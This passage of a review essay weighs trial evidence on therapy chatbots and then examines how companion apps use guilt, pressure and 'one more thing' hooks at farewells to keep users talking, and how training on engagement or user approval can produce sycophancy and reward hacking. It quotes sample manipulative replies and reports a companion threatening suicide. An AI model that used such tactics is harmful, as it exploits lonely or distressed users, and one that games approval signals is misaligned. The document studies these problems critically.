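PHQ-9 scores fell by 2.67 points more with ChatMind than with no treatment (d = −0.47, where a negative value means fewer symptoms) and by 2.47 points more with ChatGPT (d = −0.44). Neither difference reaches 3.3 points. Anxiety, well-being and scores on a second depression questionnaire, which also covers how far symptoms interfere with daily life, did not change significantly.

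Even the PHQ-9 result is fragile. Kuta and colleagues corrected for testing eight hypotheses, which left a *p*-value of 0.046 for ChatMind, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. They also used a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. A two-sided test with the same correction would have given about 0.09. They had not planned the comparison between ChatGPT and no treatment, and they did not correct it for multiple testing.

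In the direct comparison, ChatMind and ChatGPT were almost identical (d = −0.03), but the estimate is too imprecise to conclude that purpose-built therapy adds nothing. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.46 to 0.39, or from 2.6 PHQ-9 points in ChatMind's favour to 2.2 in ChatGPT's. That range includes a clear advantage for ChatGPT, as well as an advantage for ChatMind as large as the one ChatGPT had over no treatment.

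To show that two treatments are equivalent, researchers must first set a margin, the largest difference they would consider too small to matter. They then need enough participants for the whole confidence interval to fit inside that margin. For a margin of 0.2 standard deviations, a trial would need roughly 430 people in each group. Kuta and colleagues designed their trial as a pilot, and calculated that 16 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 1.24, which is larger than almost any effect in psychotherapy research.

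An older trial, by contrast, favored a purpose-built therapy chatbot. In China, He and colleagues gave 148 college students one week with either the therapy chatbot, called XiaoE, an e-book, or a generic chatbot. XiaoE did better than both alternatives on depression, and students reported a stronger alliance with it, according to Im and Woo. The trial took place before ChatGPT existed, so the generic chatbot was much weaker than current general-purpose assistants. Purpose-built products may have lost some of their advantage as those assistants improved.

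### Pooled results for cognitive behavioural chatbots

Yuan, Dong and colleagues (November 2026) pooled the results of ten randomised trials with 1,301 participants in a meta-analysis, *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression*. They found a small to medium effect on depression (d = −0.40, 95% interval −0.62 to −0.17). The effect on anxiety, which eight of the trials measured, was essentially zero (d = −0.03, −0.15 to 0.09).

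Eight of the ten chatbots in Yuan and colleagues' analysis were retrieval-based, meaning they chose from prepared replies, and only two were generative. The analysis includes the 2017 Woebot trial and the XiaoE trial, but not the Therabot trial or the one by Kuta and colleagues. Its results are therefore better evidence about scripted programs like the original Woebot than about anything built on a current language model.

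Yuan and colleagues suggest that the null result on anxiety arose because only one of the ten chatbots used exposure, in which patients gradually face what they fear. Treatment for anxiety often depends on exposure, but a chatbot that misjudges how frightened someone is could push them too fast, so developers have reason to leave it out. If that explanation is right, chatbots that read emotions better might eventually help with anxiety, but none of these trials tests this. The Therabot trial did find a large effect on anxiety, though its control group was a waitlist.

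The effect on depression also varies widely around the average. The prediction interval, which estimates where the true effect would fall in a new, similar trial, runs from −1.09 to 0.30, so a new chatbot could have a very large benefit or none. Yuan and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence as low.

Their breakdown of these ten trials by comparison group shows a larger effect against self-help books (−0.53) than against waitlists (−0.19), although chatbots should look better against a waitlist. The effect against conventional care was −0.09 and not statistically significant. The most likely explanation is that the trials also differed in other ways. Four of the five book trials recruited students or other young adults, and each of those four analyzed fewer than 90 people. One of the three waitlist trials was the largest of the ten, with 487 adults in Malawi, and its effect was only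 −0.07. It is therefore impossible to tell from these figures whether books are a harder or an easier comparison.

The small trials also tended to report larger effects, which can happen when researchers publish the small trials that worked and leave the others unpublished, although with only ten trials it could be chance. The estimates for retrieval-based chatbots (−0.25) and generative ones (−0.27) are both smaller than the overall −0.40, presumably because Yuan and colleagues gave large trials more weight in the subgroup analysis. With that weighting, the benefit for depression is closer to a quarter of a standard deviation.

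Other meta-analyses from 2026 report somewhat larger average effects. *Efficacy, User Engagement, and Acceptability of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Oriented Psychological Chatbots* reports effects on depression of −0.60 against active controls and −0.49 against passive ones such as waitlists, with no significant difference between the two. *Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions* pools 11 trials with 2,220 participants and finds an effect of −0.46, but the confidence interval runs from −1.02 to 0.10, which includes zero. The 2017 Woebot trial accounted for much of the variation among those 11 trials. Reviews like these draw on many of the same studies, so their broad agreement on the average is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent results would be.

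### Trials during pregnancy and after birth

The trial with the longest follow-up, reported in *Generative AI Chatbot Shows No Postpartum Mental Health Benefit* (Gallagher, 2026), found no benefit from Rosie, a chatbot that answers health questions for pregnant women and new parents. Researchers assigned 400 participants, mostly from racial and ethnic minority groups, to Rosie or to a monthly children's book club. After 12 months, the Rosie group scored 0.23 points lower on the PHQ-9 depression scale (95% interval 1.05 lower to 0.59 higher) and 0.10 points higher on the GAD-7 anxiety scale. Neither difference was significant.

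The trial was well controlled, but its result has limited bearing on therapy chatbots. Rosie mainly provides health information and does not treat depression. The participants also started with very little depression or anxiety. Their median scores were 3 on the PHQ-9 and 2 on the GAD-7, so a typical participant could not have improved by five points on either. The trial is still evidence against the idea that giving a friendly, knowledgeable chatbot to a whole healthy population will improve its mental health.

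Participants who used Rosie more had GAD-7 scores 1.63 points higher than those who used it less, possibly because anxious parents ask more questions. The researchers also paid participants 50 cents per question, up to $45, which makes the amount of use harder to interpret.

Woebot's trial in new mothers was closer to a test of therapy. *Woebot for Postpartum Mood and Anxiety* (Ajayi, Kueper and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 267 people who had given birth in the past three months to an eight-week programme or a waitlist. Users liked the programme and found it practical. But among the 97 participants who started with raised depression scores, the Woebot group improved by 0.7 points on an eight-question version of the PHQ-9, while the waitlist group did not change. The effect size was −0.16. Stress fell significantly more with Woebot, but it was one of several exploratory measures.

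The effect was small even though the comparison was with a waitlist, which is expected to make a treatment look more effective. Low use may be part of the reason, since the median participant opened the app on nine days in eight weeks. The trial also had too few participants to detect a modest benefit. The sponsor had planned to recruit 450 people but stopped enrolment after 296 had consented, saying it had met its diversity target early and wanted results sooner.

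*New digital therapy prevents anxiety increasing during pregnancy and after birth* (Morrow, 2026) describes a trial led by King's College London in which a self-led digital therapy significantly reduced anxiety before and after birth. The programme was for people with undiagnosed anxiety, who had more room to improve than most of Rosie's users.

### How trial design changes the estimates

As in any waitlist trial, attention and hope may account for part of Therabot's apparent effect. Heinz and colleagues tried to limit this by giving both groups similar contact with staff, but only the Therabot group received daily prompts. According to The Mental Elf, about 27% of participants were already receiving other treatment. Random assignment should have spread those people fairly evenly between the groups, but people on the waitlist could still have postponed other help because they expected to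 get Therabot in eight weeks. These factors probably make Therabot look better than it would against a self-help programme with the same reminders, but the size of the difference is unknown.

Waitlists also limit how long a comparison can last, because no untreated group remains once the control group gets the chatbot. The Therabot trial therefore can't show whether its benefit lasted beyond eight weeks. Neither can Woebot's trial in new mothers, although researchers surveyed those participants until week 16. Depression often returns, so eight weeks is a short time to judge a treatment. Only four of the ten trials Yuan and colleagues reviewed followed participants after treatment ended, for one to three months, and the timing varied too much to pool the results.

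Dropout was a serious problem in Kuta and colleagues' study. Only 92 of the 147 participants filled in the final questionnaire, and just 39% of the ChatMind group completed all nine sessions, compared with 62% of the ChatGPT group. Dropout can make a treatment look more effective than it was. For example, if the 28 people in the ChatMind group who answered the final questionnaire had each improved by 4 points and the 16 who did not had not improved at all, the average gain would be 4 points among those who answered but only about 2.5 across all 44.

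Kuta and colleagues kept the dropouts in their main analysis and used a statistical model to handle the missing scores. Such a model assumes, roughly, that people who left did as well as similar people who stayed. That assumption is doubtful here because participants who were enthusiastic about AI at the start were more likely to complete the final survey.

Most of these trials also involved people with a stake in the product. The Dartmouth team built and tested Therabot. A Woebot Health employee co-wrote the trial in new mothers. Kuta and colleagues recruited partly through an app owned by ChatMind's parent company. None of this implies dishonesty, and developers are often the only people willing to do the work. But they choose the comparison group, the outcomes and when to stop, and those choices can favour a product even when the reported numbers are correct. A trial by an independent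 team, with ChatGPT or a good self-help course as the comparison, would be more convincing than another waitlist trial from a developer.

### Whether emotional adaptation causes the improvement

None of these trials shows that adapting to a user's feelings is what makes people better. Therabot's users got an empathetic tone, CBT exercises, daily reminders and staff who called when something went wrong, while the waitlist group got none of these. Yuan and colleagues make the same point about their ten trials, whose results measure whole programs and cannot separate the effect of the conversation from that of the exercises.

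A proper test of emotional adaptation would give two groups the same language model, exercises and reminders. The chatbot would adjust its tone to the user's mood in one group and stay polite and neutral in the other. Researchers would then compare PHQ-9 scores after several months. If emotional adaptation improved scores by 0.2 standard deviations, they would need about 400 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

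Researchers who vary a chatbot's manner have mostly measured how people feel about it. In *Large Language Model-Powered Conversational Agent Delivering Problem-Solving Therapy (PST) for Family Caregivers* (2025), researchers adjusted a therapy chatbot's instructions and examples to try to make it more empathetic. Participants then rated how warm it seemed and how heard, understood and respected they felt. These ratings are useful for improving a product, but they don't show whether a caregiver was less depressed a month later. The 2023 trial of two versions of Woebot came close to testing adaptation itself, but users felt no closer to the more accurate version. A four-week trial has also varied the strength of a model's relationship-seeking behavior toward its users.

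Research on social robots supports part of the proponents' reasoning. *Examining the Potential of Social Robots to Increase Adherence in Internet-based CBT* reports that adding a social robot to an online course raised adherence, alliance and satisfaction. PHQ-9 depression scores did not improve significantly, but the participants were fairly healthy and had only three sessions, so there was little chance of seeing an improvement. Even so, the study shows that people can like a treatment more and stick to it better without a measurable improvement in their symptoms.

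Alliance forms quickly with chatbots too. In *Engagement, Feasibility, and Perceived Alliance With a Large Language Model–Enabled Mental Health*, Schäfer, Krause and Köhler (2026) studied 527 self-referred users of Clare, a voice and text chatbot. The users were highly distressed and soon reported a working alliance with it. The study had no control group. People who are already improving may also feel warmer towards the chatbot, so a link between alliance and recovery would not show which caused the other.

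Indirect comparisons don't clearly show whether adaptation is the main source of benefit. If it were, generative chatbots should do better than scripted ones, because they can respond to what a person wrote. Yuan and colleagues found almost the same effect for both, but they had only two generative trials. Kuta and colleagues cite other research in which generative chatbots had larger effects.

The results of their own trial have more than one possible explanation. ChatMind and ChatGPT both respond to a user's mood, but only ChatMind follows a course of therapy. If the two really have similar effects, their shared responsiveness could be the reason. But both groups also set aside time several times a week to put their worries into words, and both expected to benefit, while the control group did neither.

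Proponents can reply that this standard is stricter than the one for human therapy. Psychologists have argued for decades about whether therapy works mainly through specific techniques or through the relationship between patient and therapist, and clinics have kept treating people in the meantime. If a supervised chatbot reduces depression, patients benefit whether or not anyone knows why. Proponents can also defend using a waitlist as the control group, because for someone who faces a year's wait for therapy or can't afford it, the realistic alternative to a chatbot is no treatment.

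That defence was stronger in 2017 than it is now, because anyone with a phone can now open a general-purpose assistant for free, and many people in distress already do. A health service that is thinking of paying for a therapy chatbot needs to know whether it works better than a free assistant, or is at least safer. The reply about mechanism also leaves open how warm a chatbot should be. If the exercises produce most of the benefit, developers could make it considerably less warm and patients would lose little. If the warmth itself helps people recover, removing it would take away part of the treatment.

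## The case that pursuing retention turns empathy into manipulation

The warmth that may help people recover can also keep them in conversations that no longer help them. Critics of companion apps think the business model makes this likely. Muldoon and Parke argue in *Cruel companionship* (2025) that the apps can use emotionally manipulative design to turn intimacy into a commodity. Other researchers have looked for evidence by interviewing users and testing the apps.

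### From revenue to the reply

The argument begins with a financial incentive, because a company whose income rises with use wants longer and more frequent conversations. An emotionally adaptive chatbot can respond to signs in those conversations that a person is lonely, bored or about to leave. The replies that would keep that person talking are not always the ones that would help them. If the company favours whatever keeps people talking, through its instructions to the model, its product tests or training on user feedback, the chatbot will end up using people's feelings to keep them using it.

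The link between use and income is especially direct when a companion app limits free messages and charges for more. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had started romantic relationships with AI companions as young adults. One woman's companion would angrily block her when they argued. Winning him back used up her free daily messages, and then she had to pay to continue. Nothing shows that the company planned the arguments, but it could earn money from them.

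A goodbye such as "I should get to bed" is the clearest sign that a user is about to leave, whereas closing the app silently gives no warning. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, searched three sets of conversations for 60 common farewells. They found one in 23.2% of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, in 11.5% of 20,810 conversations with Flourish, a wellness companion, and in 11.8% of conversations from an earlier experiment on loneliness. Longer conversations were more likely to include a farewell, and on some platforms the share passed half. De Freitas says in the Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) that a company paid for engagement is "tempted to leverage" the moment when a user says goodbye.

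The experience of one of Chen and Hiniker's participants shows that keeping a user can differ from helping her. She had used Replika for support and decided to delete it after finishing an exam, because she no longer needed it. Her companion's farewell made her "second-guess everything", and she wondered whether to keep the app. When she logged in again several years later, the companion told her it had missed her.

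A therapist would have counted her leaving as a success. A private therapist who charges by the session also earns more from patients who stay, though, so the incentive alone doesn't produce manipulation. But therapists have professional duties to their patients, and where people wait months for care, a therapist can quickly fill an empty slot. A chatbot can take on new users without losing old ones, so the company gains nothing when someone leaves.

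### Manipulation, persuasion and warmth

Manipulation influences a person by exploiting their emotions or weaknesses instead of informing their judgement. Philosophers disagree about which kinds of influence fit that description. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) reviews several accounts, two of which cover most of critics' objections to companion apps.

On the trickery account, which the philosopher Robert Noggle defended in 1996, a manipulator tries to give someone a faulty mental state, such as a false belief, misplaced attention or an emotion that doesn't suit the situation. A guilt trip is a typical case because the target feels more guilt than they have reason to. The message "I exist solely for you" is a guilt trip if, as most people assume, software doesn't suffer when a user logs off.

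On the pressure account, a manipulator penalizes refusal without making it impossible, as in nagging and emotional blackmail. An AI companion that responds sulkily whenever its user mentions a friend applies pressure, even if the user sees what is happening.

Many writers on technology prefer to define manipulation as hidden influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out that this definition fits guilt trips and nagging badly, since people usually notice them. But influence can be partly hidden. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) defines covertness as the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. The user of a companion app may recognise a plea to stay without knowing whether the company kept that wording because it lengthens sessions.

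Suppose someone halfway through a sleep exercise tells a chatbot that they are going to bed. If the chatbot replies, "There's one step left, and it takes two minutes," and this is true, it is persuading them by giving them a reason they can weigh. "Sleep well, I hope tomorrow is easier" is ordinary warmth and leaves them free to go. "I'll be so lonely without you" has nothing to do with their sleep and makes them responsible for the chatbot's supposed feelings.

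An emotional appeal isn't necessarily manipulative. Graphic pictures of what smoking does to the body may frighten people, but the facts justify the fear. Similarly, a chatbot might urge a user in immediate danger to stay in the conversation until they have reached a crisis line. That reply uses strong emotion to discourage the user from leaving, but it responds to a real danger.

### Whether manipulation requires intent

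By some definitions, a chatbot that guilt-trips its users may not be manipulating them. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, describes Noggle's account as covering acts by which someone intentionally influences another person's attitudes. If the chatbot has no intentions and nobody at the company planned the guilt trips, on this view nobody has manipulated a user who feels guilty and stays for another hour.

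Carroll and colleagues argue that systems may learn to manipulate without their designers wanting it. A language model can pick up the behaviour from the many examples in human writing. Training that rewards clicks, approval or viewing time can also favour it. In their terms, a system has an incentive for a behaviour if that behaviour increases its reward in training. However, the system may never act on that incentive, perhaps because it had too little training to discover the behaviour.

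They therefore treat intent as a separate question and define it without assuming that the system has a mind. A system intends a behaviour if people can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. One possible test is to change the circumstances and see whether the system adapts in a way that preserves its influence. A companion that pleads with everyone who says goodbye may just be copying how people talk. If it pleaded only with users who give in to pleading and joked with the rest, the case for intent would be much stronger.

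According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Michael Klenk treats manipulation as a kind of negligence, in which someone influences others while disregarding whether the method shows them good reasons. This definition doesn't require a plan to manipulate. A company would be negligent in this sense if it tested two styles of farewell, saw that one added four minutes to the average session, and gave it to every user without asking why people stayed, even if no employee had set out to make users feel guilty.

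*Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) makes a related legal suggestion to infer intent from the designers' aims, the product's purpose or its foreseeable effects. Foreseeable effects seem the most workable basis for judging a trained system, because a company can measure a reply's effects on people far more easily than anyone can establish a model's intent. Under this standard, a company also becomes more responsible as evidence accumulates. A company that had no reason in 2023 to suspect that its chatbot guilt-tripped users would find it harder to claim ignorance after researchers had published how often its own app did so.

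### How six apps responded to a goodbye

De Freitas and colleagues measured those rates in six widely used companion apps. OpenAI's GPT-4o played the user, opening with a question or a casual remark and then exchanging four pairs of messages with the companion. The researchers then sent a farewell from a prepared list, such as "I think I'll log off now", and recorded the reply. They used a new account or a fresh conversation each time so nothing carried over, and collected 200 replies from each app. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, they picked popular characters at random.

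Two of the authors then read the replies and sorted the manipulative ones into six tactics:

- Premature exit suggests that the user is leaving too soon (34.2% of manipulative replies).
- Emotional neglect implies that leaving hurts the chatbot (21.1%).
- Pressure to respond puts questions to the user that demand an answer (19.8%).
- Fear of missing out hints at a reward for staying, such as a selfie (15.5%).
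- Restraint describes holding the user back or refusing them permission to go (13.4%).
- Ignoring the farewell means carrying on as if the user had never sent it (3.2%).

The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used more than one tactic.

| App | Showed advertising | Sold premium extras | Manipulative replies out of 200 | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PolyBuzz | Yes | Yes | 118 | 59.0% |
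| Talkie | Yes | Yes | 114 | 57.0% |
| Replika | No | Yes | 62 | 31.0% |
| Character.AI | No | Yes | 53 | 26.5% |
| Chai | Yes | Yes | 27 | 13.5% |
| Flourish | No | No | 0 | 0% |

De Freitas and colleagues report an average of 37.4% across the 1,000 replies from the five apps other than Flourish. Including Flourish would lower the average to 31.2%.

Some of the tactics are much easier to call manipulation than others. Restraint, the most alarming, appeared in 5% of the 1,000 replies. Premature exit was the most common and the mildest, since friends also say "You're leaving already?" when they mean only that they have enjoyed the evening. The published shares imply that between 24.6% and 27.3% of the replies used at least one of the other five tactics, so excluding premature exit shrinks the finding by about a third but doesn't eliminate it.

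Flourish, by contrast, focuses on well-being, and its maker is a public benefit corporation, a company committed to a public purpose as well as profit. The researchers predicted that it would not manipulate users, and it never did in 200 farewells, so a companion app can evidently let users leave without manipulating them. A true rate of up to about 1.5% could still produce zero cases by chance, but even that would be far below Chai's rate.

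Flourish's difference is harder to explain. It differs from most of the other apps in purpose, characters and business model, and a comparison of six apps can't separate the effects of each. The results for the other five don't fully fit the incentive argument either. Chai showed advertisements, yet its rate was less than half that of Replika, which showed none.

No real users took part in the audit, although the paper's abstract refers to "1,200 real farewells". GPT-4o had instructions to ask follow-up questions, so the prepared farewell probably cut off many lively conversations after only a few minutes, when surprise would be a natural response. The two coders agreed closely, but they had also designed the categories and co-written the study. The audit predates the first experiment, which ran in May 2025, and the companies may have changed their apps since.

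The 37.4% rate of manipulative replies applies only to conversations that include a farewell, which are a minority. If between 11.5% and 23.2% of conversations include one, the tactics would appear in roughly 4% to 9% of all conversations. This is only a rough estimate because the two sets of figures come mostly from different products.

### What the replies did to people

To test whether the tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues paid 1,161 US adults $3 each to talk for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion they had built on GPT-4. Participants then chose one of three farewells to send. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to receive either a neutral goodbye or one of five tactics. They left out the sixth tactic, in which the companion ignores the farewell. A button to end the conversation then appeared, but participants could keep chatting for up to ten minutes. They received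 a small bonus for the extra time but didn't know about it in advance.

| Jessie's reply | Further messages | Further seconds | Further words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral: "Goodbye and take care" | 0.23 | 16 | 2.5 |
| Fear of missing out: "I want to say one more thing" | 3.60 | 98 | 17.4 |
| Restraint: "No, you're not going" | 1.59 | 63 | 16.1 |
| Pressure to respond: "You're just going to leave?" | 1.46 | 55 | 13.8 |
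| Premature exit: "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 | 10.5 |
| Emotional neglect: "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 0.93 | 42 | 9.9 |

Every tactic beat the neutral reply on all three measures. The widely quoted figure that manipulative farewells raise engagement up to 14 times is so high mainly because people who got a neutral reply sent almost no messages. The most effective tactic added 82 seconds and between three and four messages of about five words each. That is a small effect on one person, but if it held on a real app, a million such farewells would add nearly 23,000 hours of use.

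Many of the people who kept typing were still trying to leave, so part of the measured engagement consisted of repeated goodbyes. The researchers read 250 conversations in which the participant had answered one of the five tactics, and in 75.4% the person said again that they were going. In 42.8%, the person was polite about it. One participant reassured the chatbot that it had "been more than enough" and told it to take care of itself.

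Participants also rated how they had felt just after Jessie's reply. The researchers used these ratings in a mediation analysis, which tests whether a feeling that differs between the groups statistically explains the difference in behaviour. Curiosity accounted for part of the effect of the fear-of-missing-out message on all three measures. Anger accounted for some of the extra messages and words under every tactic but not for the extra time, which suggests that people sent short retorts. Enjoyment and guilt did not account for any of the effects. The enjoyment result matters most here, because critics would have a much weaker case if people had stayed because they were enjoying themselves.

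This analysis can't prove why people stayed, since the researchers didn't assign feelings at random and participants rated them from memory. A second experiment, with 1,160 people, makes the explanation more convincing. It compared the fear-of-missing-out message with a neutral goodbye after 5 or 15 minutes of conversation. After 15 minutes, average curiosity was 68 out of 100 with the message and 52 without it, while enjoyment was about 57 in both groups. The message kept people talking just as well after 5 minutes as after 15.

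That last result poses a problem for the part of the critics' argument about reading emotions. The message worked on near-strangers, with fixed wording that ignored how they felt. An app would only have to recognise a goodbye to use it. These experiments show that a reply can keep people talking without pleasing them, but they don't show that adapting to a person's mood makes such replies more powerful. To test that, researchers would have to compare a standard message with one the chatbot chose to suit the user.

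The choice of neutral reply probably inflates the effects too. "Goodbye and take care" closes the conversation, while the other replies leave it open, and a person told there is "one more thing" will naturally ask what it is. No group received a friendly but open reply, such as "Is there anything else you'd like to talk about?", so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of manipulation from people's ordinary tendency to continue an unfinished conversation.

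The participants were also unlike the people critics worry about most. They had no history with Jessie, and they said goodbye because a pop-up prompted them to. The researchers did not select them for loneliness, depression or anxiety. Being paid could have biased the result in either direction, since some people would want to finish quickly and others might think the reply was part of the task. Guilt may matter more outside the laboratory. De Freitas and colleagues note that it usually arises in close relationships, and someone who has confided in a companion for a year may find "I need you" much harder to ignore. A single session also cannot show whether the tactics affect anyone's mental health.

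### Whether manipulation drives users away

The two experiments measured engagement in one sitting, but a company that depends on subscriptions cares more about retention. Its defenders can argue that a clingy chatbot is bad for business. De Freitas and colleagues tested this in a final study by having 1,137 adults read a short exchange from an imaginary companion app and rate, on a 100-point scale, how likely they would be to stop using it.

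The average rating was 45.6 after a neutral reply. It rose to 73.8 for restraint, 70.0 for emotional neglect and 60.2 for pressure to respond. Premature exit scored 47.9 and fear of missing out 43.0, and neither differed significantly from the neutral reply. Some people who had taken part in the first experiment had already complained about the chatbot on Reddit, calling it "clingy" and "possessive".

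The defence is therefore fairly convincing for guilt and restraint, but it fails for the tactic that kept people longest. A company that tracked retention would have good reason to remove the arm-grabbing and keep the "one more thing", which could make its companion more pleasant while preserving the most effective tactic.

In *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026), De Freitas says people are not very good at detecting this subtler kind of manipulation. His own data are less clear. Participants in the final study rated the fear-of-missing-out message as more manipulative than the neutral reply, but it didn't make them want to quit. Noticing the manipulation may still offer some protection. *The Prompt* (HBS AI Institute, 2026), a later summary of the research, reports that curiosity does less to keep people talking when they perceive an intent to manipulate.

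People's responses to an imaginary app may not predict how they treat a companion they are attached to. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants wanted to leave the companion app Kindroid but kept going back because the characters' moving faces and waving hands seemed lifelike. Such a user might dislike a companion's behaviour and stay anyway.

### Role-play and the origin of the tactics

Many companions are fictional characters, often written by other users, and fiction is full of jealous lovers and tearful partings. A language model that plays a possessive vampire will tend to act like one. A person who chose that character may want him to try to stop them from leaving, and philosophers have allowed that playing on people's emotions in drama may not be wrong. The audit can't separate wanted from unwanted drama, because its simulated users had no preferences and did not choose the characters.

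Role-play can't explain everything in the audit, however. Replika offers a single companion instead of a cast of characters, and 31% of its replies were manipulative. A user's wish to stop also lies outside the story, and a human actor would drop the role in response to it. One woman in Chen and Hiniker's study had started a relationship with a user-made character from a book she didn't know. He seemed like a gentleman but became insulting and controlling, and when she tried to break up with him, he threatened suicide. She knew he wasn't real, but the threat frightened her, and she has been afraid to try another AI relationship.

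Chen and Hiniker conclude that companion apps are "designed to hold onto their users". Their evidence shows that such replies occur on several platforms, but it comes from 16 people, some of whom had already posted publicly about their relationships, and from excerpts they chose themselves. It can't show how common the replies are or whether anyone designed them. Some conversations were also more mixed than that conclusion suggests. The Replika user who later left after her exam told her companion that she wanted to go out and meet people. It agreed that she should, then added that she would always have it.

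De Freitas and colleagues don't know where the tactics come from either. They list training, developers' instructions and side effects of fine-tuning as possibilities, and say it is unclear whether designers know how common the replies are. The companies could answer much of this from their own records. A system prompt instructing a character to delay goodbyes would show intent, and so would a product test that compared farewells and kept the one that produced the longest sessions. If neither exists, imitation of human writing becomes a more likely explanation, but it wouldn't explain why the company didn't check what its chatbot says to people who want to leave.

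## Whether training on user approval teaches a model to manipulate

Training on users' approval is one possible source of manipulative replies. Developers usually train chatbots on the judgements of paid annotators, but many are now interested in training them on the reactions of ordinary users. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) explain in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that users supply this feedback free, and that a chatbot that pleases them is likely to get more use. They also warn that such training rewards a model for influencing users by any means that works.

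### How a thumbs-up changes a model

Training on approval works much like ordinary preference training, except that the scores come from users' reactions. The company chooses a reaction it can record, such as a thumbs-up, a further message or a return visit the next day, and converts it into a number called the reward. Most replies get no reaction, so a second model, the reward model, often predicts which replies would get one. An update then adjusts the chatbot's weights, the numbers that determine what it writes, to make replies like the high-scoring ones more likely and replies like the low-scoring ones less likely.

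The update depends only on the score, not on why the user was pleased. Suppose the student who failed the anatomy resit gives a thumbs-up to a reply that blames the examiners and a thumbs-down to one that suggests asking them for feedback. Training will then make the chatbot more likely to blame the examiners, both for this student and for others who write similar messages. Because a reply can change how users feel and what they believe, and those changes affect the rating, the model can get more reward by influencing users as well as by helping with their problems.

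The best-known result of training on user approval is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. Real users seem to favour some replies that are bad for them when they rate conversations. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined feedback on conversations in which an AI assistant risked disempowering the user, for example by distorting their beliefs or steering their decisions. Those conversations had a higher share of thumbs-ups than conversations in general. People who seek that kind of help may be more generous raters, but training on their ratings would still reinforce those replies.

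Ignoring user feedback also has drawbacks. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) had models revise replies with and without the user's feedback. Revisions made with feedback fixed the user's problem significantly more often. Language models acting as judges frequently preferred the worse revision, so a developer who replaced users with an AI judge would lose some of the information users provide.

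### Chai's reward for longer conversations

The companion app Chai used engagement directly as its reward. Its researchers published the results in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023). They started with GPT-J, a small open language model, and trained it further on novels because ordinary conversation data had made it bland. They then trained reward models on the app's logs. One predicted whether the user would keep talking, another whether the user would accept the reply without asking for a different one, and a third whether both would happen. For each message, the chatbot wrote four replies and the app sent the one with the highest score.

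In a 30-day test, the researchers assigned new users to one of these reward models or to the same chatbot without one.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in average conversation length | Change in 30-day retention |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes. If 10% of new users would otherwise have been active on day 30, an increase of 30.3% would raise that to about 13%. Irvine and colleagues also report that conversation length increased by up to 70% in shorter tests. Parts of their paper are unfinished, with an "X" in place of some numbers.

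The reward that produced the longest conversations improved retention the least. Users were more likely to return after a month if the app had avoided replies that people reject, which is close to ordinary quality control. A company that wants to keep subscribers therefore has some reason not to make every conversation as long as possible.

Chai's experiment was a fairly weak form of training. It only selected among four replies the model generated, without changing the model's weights, so a manipulative reply could reach a user only if it was one of the four. The researchers did not measure well-being or manipulation. Chai had a comparatively low rate of manipulative farewells in the later audit, but this is weak evidence about the method because the app may have been running quite different models by then.

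Meta has since trained a model with the stated goal of increasing engagement. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Seven of the eight versions released to the public increased engagement in week-long tests, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

Meta's team considered users' reactions too noisy to be the main reward, so they based it on trained annotators' rankings of how engaging replies were. They also used predictions of whether users would give a thumbs-up or send another message to help select training examples. Williams and colleagues argue that annotators are harder to exploit than users, because a model generally has no information about the annotator who will rate its reply and can't tailor the reply to that person's weaknesses. But a model can still learn tricks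 that work on annotators in general.

### Heart reactions and early goodbyes

Another Meta experiment used real users' approval as a direct reward. Users of the company's assistant can put a heart on a reply, and do so for about one reply in a thousand. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict these hearts and combined it with rewards for helpfulness and safety. They trained three models, giving hearts a weight of 0 in the baseline, 0.1 in the moderate version and 0.3 in the aggressive version. Each model answered at least a million user messages.

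| Version | Change in heart reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | – | – | 0.72% |
| Moderate | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The replies became more cheerful, and the largest increases in hearts came in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. In the training data, users had often put hearts on messages that ended a conversation pleasantly. The model learned to say goodbye more often, and the aggressive version sometimes did so turn after turn while the user kept writing. Both trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

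Researchers call it reward hacking when a model raises its score through a shortcut that its developers didn't intend. Here the shortcut was to say goodbye early, the opposite of pressing users to stay. Meta had chosen hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week, yet Han and colleagues suspect that the early goodbyes would reduce long-term engagement. Training on approval reinforces whatever tends to accompany the chosen signal, and developers may not know what that is until they read the replies. Evidently, it doesn't push every model towards retaining users.

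The fall in helpfulness shows that training a model on real users' approval can make it worse at meeting other goals. The researchers did not test for manipulation, so the experiment can't show whether this training also teaches it.

### Simulated users in therapy-talk

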